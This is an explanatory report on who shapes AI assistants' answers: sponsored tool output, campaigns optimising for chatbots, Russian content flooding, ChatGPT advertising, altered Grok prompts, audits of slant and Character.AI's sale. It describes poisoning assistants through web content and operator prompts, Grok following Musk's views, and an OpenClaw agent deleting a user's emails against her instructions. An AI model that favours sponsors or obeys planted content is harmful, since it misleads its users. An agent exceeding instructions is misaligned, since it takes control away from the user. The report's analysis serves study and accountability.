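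Pouryousef and colleagues propose a standard set of fields for every paid item in an MCP reply. The fields would show that the item is sponsored, who the advertiser is, why the tool selected the item, what the tool's owner stands to earn from it and where the link goes. The user's software would display this information next to the item, whatever the model wrote. They would apply the requirement to MCP as a whole because rules for advertising networks would miss the many tool owners who insert their own advertisements.

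This would fix the model's omissions but not the tool owner's, because an owner who now hides a commission behind a redirect has no obvious reason to fill in the form honestly. The researchers suggest checking each declaration against the links in the same reply, since many affiliate links contain a recognisable code. The proposal also relies on the assistant's maker being willing to display the label, since that company often makes the software that would show it. If the tenant reacts to the label as the book buyers did, she may read it and follow the recommendation anyway.

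### Campaigns that write for chatbots

Political campaigns have also begun trying to influence what assistants say about candidates. Dustin Lloyd, a Democrat running for Missouri's state legislature, found that chatbots had only basic information about him, according to The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026). When someone asked a chatbot whom to support in the primary, it recommended his opponent, Tanya Lakins, for her focus on small businesses, which was also Lloyd's focus. He added a page of questions and answers about himself to his website, and the chatbot then recommended him.

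Lloyd was acting on a report from CampSight, a tool launched in June 2026 by a progressive group that recruits young candidates. The practice is called answer engine optimisation, and it works because assistants now search the web for current events instead of relying only on their training. Caucus AI, a firm that studies the subject, added text to Wikipedia and found it in a chatbot's answer about 12 minutes later.

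Larger campaigns can buy more than a page of questions and answers. A consulting firm proposed to make chatbots present Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts, as the better choice on key issues. The proposal appears in documents obtained by Reuters and described in The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*. The firm suggested publishing hundreds of policy pages, paying for placements on sites that chatbots already cite, and revising the material until the chatbots' answers matched his platform. Such services cost from hundreds of dollars a month to tens of thousands. The documents are a sales pitch, and the article doesn't state whether the campaign accepted it.

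The people who sell or give away these tools are the most confident about them. Jordan Haines, who leads the CampSight team, told Marketplace (*Candidates campaign for AI attention*, 2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots tell voters. Beth Simone Noveck, a Northeastern University professor who studies AI and democracy, told The New York Times that the models are too changeable for anyone to control the process reliably. Lloyd's experience fits both views. One chatbot changed one answer, which could have varied from day to day anyway. But Lloyd was also so little known that a single new page may have been most of what the chatbot could find about him.

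Cameron Hickey, who heads the National Conference on Citizenship, estimates that about 25% of eligible voters have consulted chatbots when deciding how to vote. Election conversations can still be a small share of Anthropic's records, because a voter needs only one such conversation to count toward the estimate. Chatbots sometimes name a candidate, as McQue (2026) reported for NPR a day before the midterms in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. But none of this reporting measures votes. If Lakins also rewrites her website, the two efforts may cancel out and again leave the choice to the assistant and its search provider.

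Not every publisher takes part, though. Dewey Square Group, a public-affairs firm, found that far-right sites and sites with a very poor record of accuracy had made themselves easier for AI tools to read than centre-left or highly accurate ones had. A newspaper may have good reasons to protect its work by keeping AI companies out, but assistants then rely more on the sites that let them in. If the local paper blocks the tenant's assistant, most of what it can still read about the rent cap may come from the association and the union, which gives an advantage to the side with the better web editor.

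### Flooding the web or filling gaps

Foreign states can also publish material aimed at assistants. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of at least 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It put out over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned in early 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, then tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network, and the chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers.

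Researchers disagree about the reason. One explanation, known as LLM grooming, is that millions of articles get into the models' training text and search results until the models treat the claims as common knowledge. The other is that chatbots cite such sites only where they find little else, a gap known as a data void. If volume alone works, anyone with enough money could sway every assistant on any subject, whereas a reliance on data voids would limit outside parties to subjects that reliable sources have neglected.

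In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) argued that chatbots repeat Kremlin-linked claims because reliable information on them is scarce, rather than because of deliberate grooming. They put 13 questions about such claims to four chatbots from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to a summary by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). The summary also reports a retest of two of NewsGuard's questions, in which ChatGPT and Copilot both called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers. Fact-checks of those claims were available by then, so the information was no longer missing.

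Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), a much larger audit, similarly reports that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda far less than earlier work suggested, especially when answering general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots do give the Kremlin's view, they question it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro attribute the earlier alarm mainly to studies that used too few questions and models.

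Yet two other studies from 2026 found serious problems. The Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit, chose subjects that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. Its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers. The think tank Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian propaganda organisation that Yevgeny Prigozhin founded. About one in six supported the claims, 31% used them without mentioning where they came from, and 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Carl Miller, who co-wrote the Demos study, was most worried about companion apps, where users talk to the same character for a long time.

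The studies disagree largely because they use different questions. Questions about obscure falsehoods will produce alarming results, while the questions people usually ask about Ukraine will produce reassuring ones. Ridl, a site about Russian politics, similarly argues that the findings on gaps don't contradict NewsGuard's. On the present evidence, gaps explain more than volume does. But a state can create a gap by inventing a story, since no newspaper will have covered an event that never happened. Lawfare describes how such a story spreads through fringe sites in the same distinctive words, so that a search for those words finds little else. Spreading a story this way is both flooding and gap-filling.

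The sources that assistants cite also differ between languages. NATO's centre for strategic communications examined 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants around Latvia's 2026 election. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) reports that 34.6% of the answers in Russian cited a source that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The share didn't rise as the election approached, which suggests that the cause was mostly how the assistants search and not a special effort to sway the vote. An assistant can cite a source without endorsing it, but two Latvians who asked the same assistant the same question in different languages could still have read answers based on quite different material, even if nobody at the company intended it.

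Developers have some power to stop this. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose makers removed the Pravda network and other sanctioned sites from its training text. GDI suggests that assistants exclude sites on a regularly updated list of those linked to hostile states. Either measure would reduce how much Russian propaganda assistants repeat, but would also give the developer, or whoever compiles the list, a say over which sources count as hostile. If the only page on a subject is excluded, the assistant has to indicate that it lacks information, which models don't always do well.

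### Whether an assistant can shield its user

An assistant has some advantages over its user when dealing with persuaders. It can read every offer without getting tired, it is less likely to pick products tagged "Sponsored", and the leading models disregard most made-up awards and scare stories. Users can strengthen this protection by stating what they want. When Allouah and colleagues told their agents to put price first, the agents became more sensitive to price and gave less weight to the shop's "Overall Pick" tag, although they still favoured products in some positions on the page.

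General warnings are less useful. When Wang added a note to the system prompt that some tools came from commercial partners, only one model of five, Claude Sonnet 4.6, became noticeably less likely to choose the promoted tool. Changing what the agent reads worked better. When the directory listed each tool's limits in separate fields and left out the sales text, the smaller OpenAI model picked the tool that could do the job 88% of the time, up from 49%. An assistant could in principle do this for itself by reducing every web page to a table of facts before comparing them. This suits details like file sizes better than arguments about a rent cap, which depend mostly on which facts are included.

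Reading persuasive text may also affect an agent in ways that its answer doesn't reveal. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Propagation*, exposed agents to persuasive conversation unrelated to their task, then had them do web research. The agents took 56% longer than usual and visited 16% more sites. How easily an agent was persuaded didn't predict how much its later work changed. The extra work might be harmless or even useful, but it means that checking an assistant's stated opinions isn't enough to rule out an effect.

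The protection is also likely to be unequal. Older and smaller models gave in more often in the simulated market, and the people Haiku represented in Anthropic's market didn't realise they were getting worse deals. If companies keep their strongest models for subscribers, the roughly 17 in 18 ChatGPT users who don't pay would have weaker protection and, if they didn't notice the worse deals either, little reason to complain.

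An operator can also undermine the defence without telling the assistant to favour a sponsor. Agents penalise sponsored items less when told in the system prompt that they work for a booking platform, according to research by Wadi and Ma cited by Pouryousef and colleagues.

An assistant that shields its user from persuasion also filters what the user reads, and even light filtering can decide a close contest if the company applies it to one side only. An assistant that removed the boasts from the association's leaflets but not from the union's would be campaigning for the union, though the tenant would see only a sober summary. An auditor could check for this as Wang tested the effect of praise, by changing one thing and keeping the rest of the text the same. If the auditor swapped the names on the association's and the union's pages, a fair assistant should treat each argument as it did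 before. The assistant might reasonably give more weight to one group because of its record for accuracy, though, and the auditor would then have to judge whether the record justified the difference.

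## Records of what developers and operators have done with deployed assistants

Experiments and tests show what someone who controls an assistant could do. Of the things companies have actually done with assistants, advertising is the best documented, because users can see the ads and OpenAI publishes its rules for them.

On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that free users of ChatGPT and subscribers to Go, its $8-a-month plan, would start seeing advertisements below the chatbot's answers. Two days earlier, Google had said it had no current plans for advertisements in its Gemini app, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI promised that advertisements would not influence answers, advertisers would not see conversations, users would always have a way to avoid advertisements, and it would not optimise ChatGPT for time spent. The first test began in the United States on 9 February. By 11 August,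 ChatGPT was also showing advertisements in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By 21 October, they were available in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*).

Advertising income grew just as fast. Maier and colleagues mention reports of about $100 million a year within six weeks of the launch, and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the rate at $1 billion a year by the end of August. With more than a billion weekly users, that is under a dollar a year for each user. Roughly one weekly user in eighteen pays for ChatGPT, so advertising brought in less than $18 a year per subscriber, while even a Go subscriber pays $96 a year at the American price. This supports Schneier's argument that companies that depend on subscriptions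 need their customers' trust, although the balance between subscription and advertising income could change if advertising keeps growing.

### How ChatGPT chooses an advertisement

Advertisers using OpenAI's advertising system describe in ordinary language the kinds of conversation they want to appear in. The system compares this description and the advertisement with the user's current chat. If she has left personalisation on, it can also use her past chats, saved memories and the advertisements she has clicked or hidden. When several advertisements fit, the system weighs their relevance and each advertiser's bid. In February, OpenAI had said only that it would show the most relevant one first.

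According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the chat model runs on separate systems and can't see an advertisement unless the user shares it, so advertisements aren't supposed to affect the conversation. But the conversation does affect which advertisements the user sees. If the tenant has told ChatGPT that she wants to leave her flat, she might see an advertisement for a removal firm while she asks about something else. The firm would learn only totals, such as how many people saw or clicked its advertisement.

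OpenAI's original announcement excluded ads from conversations about health and politics. OpenAI has since narrowed the rule on health and repeatedly changed the rules on who can advertise.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|
| 9 February | No advertisements near topics such as health, mental health or politics |
| April | Medical, legal and financial advice no longer blocked by default |
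| 10 August | Some health and finance companies can advertise after manual review, but legal services can't |
| 20 November | Licensed American lawyers can advertise too |

Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) found that OpenAI had updated the February announcement three times without correcting its broader statement about sensitive topics. The current ad exclusion covers sensitive health conditions affecting the user, a relative or a close friend, and people in serious difficulty, such as those at risk of losing their homes. A general question about vitamins could therefore carry an advertisement.

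The political rule has been stricter. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) bans advertisements for or against a candidate, a referendum or a public policy, and even public service announcements from governments. Neither the landlords' association nor the tenants' union could pay to appear below an answer about the rent cap. It is less clear whether other advertisers could. OpenAI's page for users rules out all advertisements near politics, while the detailed policy lists political advocacy, persuasion, campaigning and mobilisation, and a neutral question about how the cap would work doesn't obviously fall into any of those categories.

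The company sets these rules and can change them at any time. Its changes to the health rule took only a few months and needed nobody's consent.

### What outsiders can check

*The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa, is the first detailed independent study of these advertisements. The researchers created 91 simulated accounts, meant to represent people of different incomes and races, and used them to hold more than 127,000 conversations based on 335 prompts. The accounts received 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers, or about three for every hundred conversations. Three of the researchers presented their analysis to a wider audience in October (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*).

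ChatGPT's advertisements were clearly separate from its answers and mostly promoted companies rather than particular products, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Accounts that represented poorer people were more likely to see them. The odds of seeing an advertisement fell by about 2% for each extra $1,000 of median household income, so an account modelled on a neighbourhood $30,000 richer had odds about 45% lower. The researchers couldn't tell whether this pattern came from OpenAI's system, advertisers' choices or the accounts' own conversations. They found no clear difference by race, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

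SE Ranking, a company that sells tools for tracking advertisements, ran a larger test with 50,006 commercial prompts to ChatGPT on 23 July. Advertisements appeared with 26% of the answers. Deda (2026), in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, also compared the advertisements with the answers above them. The answer cited the advertiser's website in 3.6% of cases and mentioned its brand in 4.4%.

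Those low figures are evidence against the crudest form of influence, in which buying an advertisement also gets a company recommended, but they have no baseline. The 4.4% rate would be suspicious if ChatGPT would have mentioned the same brands in 2% of answers without any advertising, but a baseline of 6% would mean that advertising might have hurt them. A better test would measure how often ChatGPT recommends a brand in the months before and after the brand starts advertising, and compare the change with that for similar brands that never advertise.

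Even that test would miss a slant that comes from training. Suppose OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a way that led people towards more conversations about things to buy. No advertiser would have influenced any answer, and the advertising system would still be separate. Subscribers who see no advertisements would get the same slant as free users, so comparing the two groups would not reveal it. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights objects that users without access to the training can't check whether it favours one product over another. There is no evidence that OpenAI has trained ChatGPT in this way.

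It is also hard to check whether OpenAI follows its exclusions. In SE Ranking's test, advertisements accompanied 29% of prompts about health care and the same share of prompts about news and politics. These figures don't prove a violation, because the prompts were commercial. Many of the news prompts asked about newspaper subscriptions, and more than half the advertisements in that category had no real connection with the question. A proper check would require the private conversations that the rules are meant to protect, which only OpenAI has.

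OpenAI reported in March that advertisements had no effect on its measures of users' trust and that few people dismissed them. The company didn't publish the measures. The finding is plausible, but it is little evidence of how people would react to a slanted answer.

### What other companies have chosen

Microsoft put advertisements in Bing's chatbot well before OpenAI put them in ChatGPT, as *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) notes. Google extended advertising to AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December. In AI Mode, Google's conversational search, SE Ranking found advertisements on 29% of commercial prompts, close to ChatGPT's rate. The advertiser's site was among the answer's sources in 11.5% of cases, three times as often as in ChatGPT. That may be because Google's advertisements matched the questions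 better, or because companies that buy search advertising also work hard on their search rankings. Neither the Gemini app nor Claude carried sponsored buttons in March 2026, though Google had not ruled them out, according to Search Engine Land.

Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram, except in some places, such as the European Union. Meta says it excludes conversations about religion, health, politics and sexual orientation. The commercial influence therefore appears in users' feeds rather than in the assistant's answers. Elon Musk went furthest in August 2025, when he told advertisers that xAI planned to let them appear in Grok's suggestions when a user is looking for a solution to a problem.

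Anthropic decided in February 2026 to keep Claude free of advertisements, sponsored links and product placements that users didn't ask for. Its post *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of someone who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant that depends on advertisers has a reason to consider whether the conversation could lead to a sale, as well as what might be causing the problem. Anthropic argued that even advertisements kept apart from the answers would give it a motive to keep people talking longer. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and subscribers, so the promise costs it less than it would cost a company with a billion mostly free users. It said that it might have to revisit the decision and would do so openly. The promise also wouldn't stop an outside tool from inserting advertisements into the material Claude reads, as some of the tools that Pouryousef and colleagues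 examined do.

### Grok's political answers

Companies have been much less open about political defaults than about advertising. The exception is xAI, whose openness is partly involuntary because its assistant, Grok, answers questions publicly on the social network X. Grok's owner, Elon Musk, also complains publicly when he dislikes its replies.

In February 2025, users found an instruction to Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Supporters of the strong form worry about this kind of filtering, and one beneficiary here was Musk, who controls xAI. An xAI executive said a new employee had made the change without asking, and the company removed the instruction.

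The better-known episode began on 14 May. People who tagged Grok under posts about other subjects received replies about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. One had asked about a baseball player's pay. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and received a reply about the same subject. The replies were so similar that she concluded someone had written the answer into the system. Grok also told some users that its creators had instructed it to treat the genocide as real, but a chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had made similar claims about the treatment of white farmers there.

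The replies stopped within hours. On the evening of 15 May, xAI said that someone had altered the system prompt of Grok's account on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time the previous day. The change directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. xAI said the change had bypassed its review process and broken its policies, but did not name the person who made it. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

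People noticed because the instruction worked so badly. If Grok had raised South Africa only when users asked about it, each of them would have seen one slanted answer to a reasonable question and had nothing odd to report. The episode shows that one person could change a popular assistant's political answers overnight, but there is no sign that it persuaded anyone. Velez and colleagues used a far more careful stealth instruction, and it barely moved opinion in eight weeks.

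xAI did publish the prompts, and outsiders soon had reason to read them. In early July the company added a line telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well supported. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler in replies on X. xAI deleted that line and later apologised, blaming a separate change to the code around the model. For about 16 hours, it explained, old instructions had led Grok to copy the tone of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. On that account, neither the model itself nor any stated aim of the company was responsible, and strangers on X supplied much of the content.

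xAI released Grok 4 the same week. When the programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or the Palestinians, it searched X for Musk's opinions before replying. Willison found nothing in the system prompt that told it to do this. xAI said that the model, when asked for an opinion, reasoned that it belonged to xAI and looked up what the company or Musk thought. The company then instructed Grok to form its own view rather than follow Musk's or xAI's. So an owner's opinions can apparently influence an assistant's answers even if nobody tells the assistant to follow them.

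Deliberate changes to Grok also continued. On 10 July a user asked it for the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it named misinformation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it by morning. The next day's version named low birth rates. The New York Times measured the effect of such changes by asking Grok a set of standard survey questions under several of its published prompts (*How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, 2025). By 11 July, the updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion.

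This is the clearest record of an owner deliberately changing an assistant's politics. Musk got the one answer he wanted within a day, but shifting the assistant's answers overall in one direction was harder, at least with prompts alone. Retraining might shift them further, and people reading the published prompts would not see that change.

### An operator that chose the sources

In August 2025, Trump Media, the company behind Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, added an AI search tool to the site. Perplexity, an AI search company, supplied the technology, and Trump Media was the operator. When Axios tried the tool on political questions, the sources it listed were overwhelmingly conservative outlets, most often Fox News. Perplexity's own website listed a wider range of sources for the same questions. Perplexity said that its customers can limit which sites the tool draws on, and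 that the choice was Trump Media's.

A list of permitted sources is a simple way to filter answers without instructing the tool to argue for anything. But the answers didn't always suit the owner. The Washington Post found that the tool described tariffs as a tax on Americans and rejected the claim that the 2020 election was stolen. Conservative outlets may report facts their readers dislike, and the model can also draw on its training. The users had already chosen Trump's network, so the tool probably reinforced views more often than it changed them.

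### Audits of political slant

Grok and Truth Social are unusual because their owners have well-known politics. For other assistants, researchers have to infer a political slant from the answers, and the result depends heavily on who judges those answers.

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed more than 10,000 Americans the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents saw nearly all the models as left-leaning, and on many questions both Democrats and Republicans saw this slant. They rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's as the least. Briefly instructing the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. These ratings measure what users would notice, but they can't separate bias from accuracy, because an accurate answer may look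 slanted if the evidence favours one side.

A second method compares an assistant's responses to matched requests. In November 2025, Anthropic tested six models on 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay supporting a policy and one for an essay opposing it, and had a Claude model grade whether both got equally good help. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97% and Grok 4 at 96%, while GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Grok's high score is surprising after the events of that summer, but an assistant can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still take a side when asked for its opinion.

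The newer Claude Opus 4.7 did far worse on the matched requests in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. The models and scoring rules differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show how much a developer's choice of test could affect how fair its assistant looks.

A chatbot's answer can be wrong for a particular voter without leaning consistently left or right, so voters need a different test. Before the October 2025 Dutch election, the Dutch data protection authority gave four chatbots profiles of invented voters whose views matched a party's positions in established voting guides. The chatbots put one of the same two parties first in 56% of cases, either Geert Wilders's far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks–PvdA, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%. Parties nearer the centre hardly ever came first, even for voters whose views matched theirs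 exactly.

No company seems to have wanted that result, which helps two opposing parties. The most likely cause is that the models' training text discusses those parties far more. A centrist voter who follows the advice is affected the same way whatever the cause. Answers can also vary with the user, as Hsu reported, and with the language of the question, as in Latvia. Asking an assistant a question once, in English and with no user history, may therefore miss the answer that many voters get.

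### What governments require

Governments can also put pressure on these defaults. An American executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. The order covers what the government buys, not the assistant that the tenant uses at home. But a company might train one model to satisfy its largest customers and sell it to everyone. The officials who judge neutrality also have their own political views.

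China's rules for generative AI services offered to the public, in force since August 2023, require them to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers must have a bank of test questions that their model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. They must also have a second bank, on subjects such as China's political system and history, where the model may refuse no more than 5%, so a model that refused every political question would fail.

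For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked language models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. A model might refuse because it learned from censored text or because its developer trained it to. The Chinese models also refused more often than OpenAI's and Meta's when asked in English, where they had plenty of uncensored text to learn from, which suggests that training to refuse matters more than censored text.

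China comes closest of all the cases here to the strong form of the claim. One party sets the defaults of every assistant legally available in the country, so users can't avoid those defaults by switching to a competitor. But the same state also controls newspapers, broadcasters and the internet, and nobody has shown how much the assistants add to that control.

### The sale of Character.AI

Control of an assistant can also pass to someone new. Character.AI, founded in 2021 by former Google researchers, is a companion service where users create characters and talk to them. Investors once valued it at more than a billion dollars. It settled several lawsuits that accused it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide, and in 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. On 12 October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy in Delaware (*Chapter 11 Update and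 Transaction Notice* (2026)).

Two days later, a group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address child safety and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The draft contract for bidders contained none of the nine conditions on user data that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). On 14 November, Character.AI chose an opening bidder for the app and its data: Smirks and Pangs, a firm that had existed for one day and offered $10 million. Character.AI tried to keep the name of the firm's owner secret, but the judge insisted on disclosure, and the owner was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

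The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to Character.AI's auction of user data, which included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The opening offer put no privacy limits on the buyer, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. The attorneys general also argued that the company had promised users never to sell their data (Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*).

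Smirks and Pangs won Character.AI's bankruptcy auction in early December with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. The purchase covers the brand, the apps and the AI models, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The buyer will not receive minors' accounts or data (24matins, *Character.AI bradée après sa faillite*, 2026), so the states got part of what they wanted. A court is due to decide at a hearing on 7 and 8 December whether the sales go ahead (Faisal, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, 2026).

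After the sale, an adult user's companion may seem the same, with its name, manner and old conversations intact, but the new owner, Octave, would decide how it behaves. Octave could replace the model, make the characters warmer or more insistent, add advertisements, or analyse years of confidences to learn what each user responds to. Character.AI's chief executive has said that Octave is committed to the platform's safety standards, and nothing suggests that it plans any of these changes.

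Supporters of the strong form expect an assistant to gain influence by earning its user's trust over time. Here the buyer gets that trust without earning it. Someone whose human adviser retires knows that the replacement is a stranger and can be careful for a while. A companion's user gets no such warning unless she reads the business news or a notice about new terms. She can delete her account, but companion users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* described how hard it is to leave.

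The price was low, at roughly $1.70 for each of the about 19 million American accounts that remain without the minors' accounts, though many of them may be dormant. Chen and colleagues paid more than that for a single conversation between a stranger and their political chatbot. A campaign or a foreign state with a front company could afford such a purchase, and the attempt to hide the buyer's name shows that such a buyer might try to make one quietly.

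The low price may also be weak evidence against the strong form. If daily access to millions of people gave an owner great power over what they believe, someone should have been willing to pay far more for it. But the buyer also took on high running costs and scrutiny from regulators, and bidders had only seven weeks between the bankruptcy filing and the auction. Investors were also pricing subscriptions and advertising, and a buyer interested in political influence had good reason to avoid a sale that 42 attorneys general were examining.

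## Legal and institutional proposals for keeping an assistant loyal to its user

If the court approves the sale of Character.AI, Octave will have to obey privacy and consumer law, but it won't owe users the loyalty that a lawyer owes a client. Some legal scholars think the companies behind assistants should owe users similar loyalty. Others would rather give people assistants that no large company controls. A bill in Congress would require companies to disclose when someone has paid to influence an assistant's answer.

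### The duty of loyalty

A fiduciary is someone who must put another person's interests ahead of their own. In American common law, anyone who agrees to act for another person and under that person's control is a fiduciary, as Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. The law calls the fiduciary the agent and the other person the principal. The agent owes the principal loyalty as well as care, where care means the competence and diligence normal for that kind of work. A principal cannot spell out every wish in advance, and the duty of loyalty is supposed to cover the wishes left unstated.

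In Desai and Riedl's example, a user tells an AI agent to buy a phonograph for under $450. It buys one with all the features she wanted for $350. Another seller had the identical model for $300, but the agent's maker has a deal with the first seller, perhaps including a commission. The user may well be pleased, since she spent $100 less than she was prepared to. But the agent has still broken its duty, because her limit was the most it could spend if it had to, not permission to spend an extra $50 for its maker's benefit. The proper comparison is with a loyal agent, which would have paid $300.

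Desai and Riedl mention a real shopping service that takes a 20% commission. At that rate, the assistant's maker would earn $70 on the $350 phonograph and the seller would keep $280, less than the cheaper shop charges. All of the user's extra $50 would therefore go to the maker.

In another version of the example, nobody pays a commission, but the agent prefers the more expensive seller because that seller has promised to work against animal cruelty, which fits the values the agent learned in training. Desai and Riedl think this also breaks the duty. This version matters more for the strong form of the claim, because a developer could influence purchases or opinions this way without taking money from anyone. Some users would approve of the choice, but the agent could have asked them first.

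Before applying the duty, a court would have to decide whose agent the assistant is. OpenAI's published rules include an example in which a model works for an imaginary shop, Acme, and is told not to mention other shops. When a customer asks for a competitor's product, OpenAI considers it correct for the model to steer her back to Acme's. Desai and Riedl point out that such an agent would legally be the shop's, not the customer's. That seems acceptable if she knows it. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes the harder case, in which a platform offers shoppers an agent to help them and secretly instructs it to prefer certain sellers.

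Desai and Riedl don't want courts to treat the software itself as a legal agent, partly because companies could then blame it for their own failures. Air Canada tried this after its chatbot wrongly promised a customer a discount, suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. Desai and Riedl would instead have developers train for loyalty alongside the usual aims of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which would leave developers to police themselves. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) would place duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour on the developer. The duty of loyalty would forbid a developer from letting its interest in engagement or revenue drive design choices that put users' welfare second.

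A duty like this works best where there is a price to compare. If the tenant's assistant argues against the rent cap, a court has nothing like the $300 phonograph to compare with its answer. The court would need evidence of the company's reasons, such as a system prompt or internal messages, to distinguish a slant meant to serve the company from an honest default that happens to suit it.

### Assistants that users control

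The duty of loyalty restricts what the company can do but leaves it in control. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) propose moving control to the user. A platform agent is their term for an assistant that a large internet company runs in its own interest. They expect platform agents to win by default, because such companies already have the users and the data, and have billions in AI investment to recoup. An agent advocate would represent only its user and run on her own device or on a private, encrypted cloud server. It could, for example, fetch her social media feeds without the tracking or deal directly with a seller's agent.

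Kapoor and colleagues want governments to pay for open models and the computing power to run them. Most capable open models come from platform companies or from Chinese firms that must follow their government's rules. Under their proposals, competition regulators would stop platforms from shutting out users' agents, and users would have the right to take their data to another provider. Each agent would carry credentials that identify who is responsible for it and could also certify its duty to its user. Clearinghouses would handle transactions between agents and watch for fraud and collusion.

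Platforms can still shut agents out. In March 2026, an American judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose shopping agent had been using Amazon's site while passing as a human visitor. Without a right of access, even a loyal shopping agent may be unable to use shopping sites for its user.

Kapoor and colleagues also answer several objections, including that agent advocates aren't feasible because nobody knows how to make an agent reliably loyal and because earlier attempts to decentralise the internet mostly failed. They reply that their proposals would help, and that agents can escape the network effects that defeated those attempts, for instance by running one group chat across several messaging services. Events have partly supported this reply. OpenClaw, a program that runs on the user's own computer with a model the user chooses, reached two million weekly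 users. But it also deleted some of a Meta security researcher's emails, ignoring her instructions about archiving, so an agent can fail its user even when it serves no one else.

Another objection is that companies that make agent advocates have the same profit motive as everyone else and may later turn their products into platform agents. This objection is harder to answer. Open models allow a competitor to build a replacement if a company changes course. But Kapoor and colleagues accept that few people will build their own agents and expect small companies to do it for them, so users would be trusting a small company instead of a large one, and small companies can be bought. According to Desai and Riedl, OpenAI has since bought OpenClaw. A legal duty that binds every later owner would answer this objection better than open models do, which suggests that agent advocates need the duty of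 loyalty as well.

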